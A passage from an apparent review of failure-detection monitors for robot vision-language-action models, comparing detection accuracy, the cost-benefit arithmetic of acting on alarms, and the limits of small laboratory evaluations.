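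*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that labelled failures help. It compared several monitors of π0.5 on 600 simulated runs. SAFE, a classifier that learns from activations in successful and failed runs, had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.793 for ACE. On tasks absent from the monitors' training, SAFE scored 0.896 and ACE 0.843. A novelty detector that used the same activations without failure labels fell from 0.904 to 0.634 on these new tasks. Activations alone are therefore not enough, because a monitor trained without failure labels can flag a run as failing just because the task is new.

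Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the need for failed runs in training by fitting a linear function of the activations to estimate how much of a task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm when progress falls too far behind that of a typical successful run. It had an AUROC of 0.78 on six real tasks. Like the step counter, it benefits because failing robots are often slow, but this monitor is designed to measure slowness.

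### Whether acting on an alarm helps

Detecting a failure is useful only if someone can do something about it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving the full state of a simulation at regular points, restoring it, and trying different responses. They simulated 128,340 alternative continuations using two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

Researchers checked 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT for any saved point from which the robot had at least a 50% chance of success. Only 14 runs had such a point if the robot carried on as before. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases any object it holds and backs away before trying again, 33 did. The same script did not help π0.5 overall, and it made recovery less likely for deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. An alarm's value therefore depends on the available response as well as on the monitor.

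The simplest response is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and the time for a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so an alarm saves only the time that remains, which is worth at most about 0.23. A false alarm wastes a reset and requires another attempt, at a total cost of about 1.24. The monitor breaks even when its false-alarm rate is

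f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail and d the share of failures caught. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs. Even a perfect detector that stopped every failing run at once could afford false alarms on only about 3% of successes.

Real monitors have less room for false alarms. A monitor that measures how long the gripper has stayed nearly still caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. That reduces the saving to 0.09 and the break-even false-alarm rate to 1.0%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening.

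Only one monitor in *RESCUE* measures disagreement between proposed movements. It samples eight movements from π0.5 and computes their spread. It raised false alarms on just 2.3% of successful runs, but the estimated cost was still slightly higher with the monitor than without it. Because it passed all five of the study's tests of detection and timing, someone relying on those tests alone would have recommended it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test ensembles or weight perturbation.

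The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failure wastes only time and a reset. If each failure also did damage worth one more reset, and an alarm prevented that damage, the break-even rate for the stillness monitor would rise from 1% to about 11%, and its rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. The alarm would have to come before the damage, which is far from certain. In the runs that the scripted recovery could have saved, it typically had to start by around step 64.

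Alarms are also more useful when failures are common. A monitor modelled on SAFE lowered costs in three of six tests with the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. In one of them, 34% of runs failed.

### From the laboratory to regular use

The real-robot results come from laboratory tests of 50 runs (Lee and Har), 152 runs (Römer and colleagues) and 399 runs (Podolinsky and colleagues). None of these studies reports how a monitor performed on robots or vehicles in regular use. They also provide little evidence on whether alarms would improve a real robot's results. Lee and Har computed their scores from recorded runs, and Podolinsky and colleagues show a few examples of corrections after an alarm but do not measure how often such corrections work.

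The robots in these tests failed much more often than would be acceptable in a useful robot. In Römer and colleagues' real-robot test, 44% of runs failed and about 78% of the alarms were correct. If the monitor had the same error rates but 5% of runs failed, only about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

The tests are also too small to establish the low false-alarm rates that *RESCUE* calls for. Lee and Har's cup test had 30 successful runs, and even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that many, the result would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3% takes about 100 successful runs without a false alarm, and a change of camera, lighting or task could make those runs unrepresentative.
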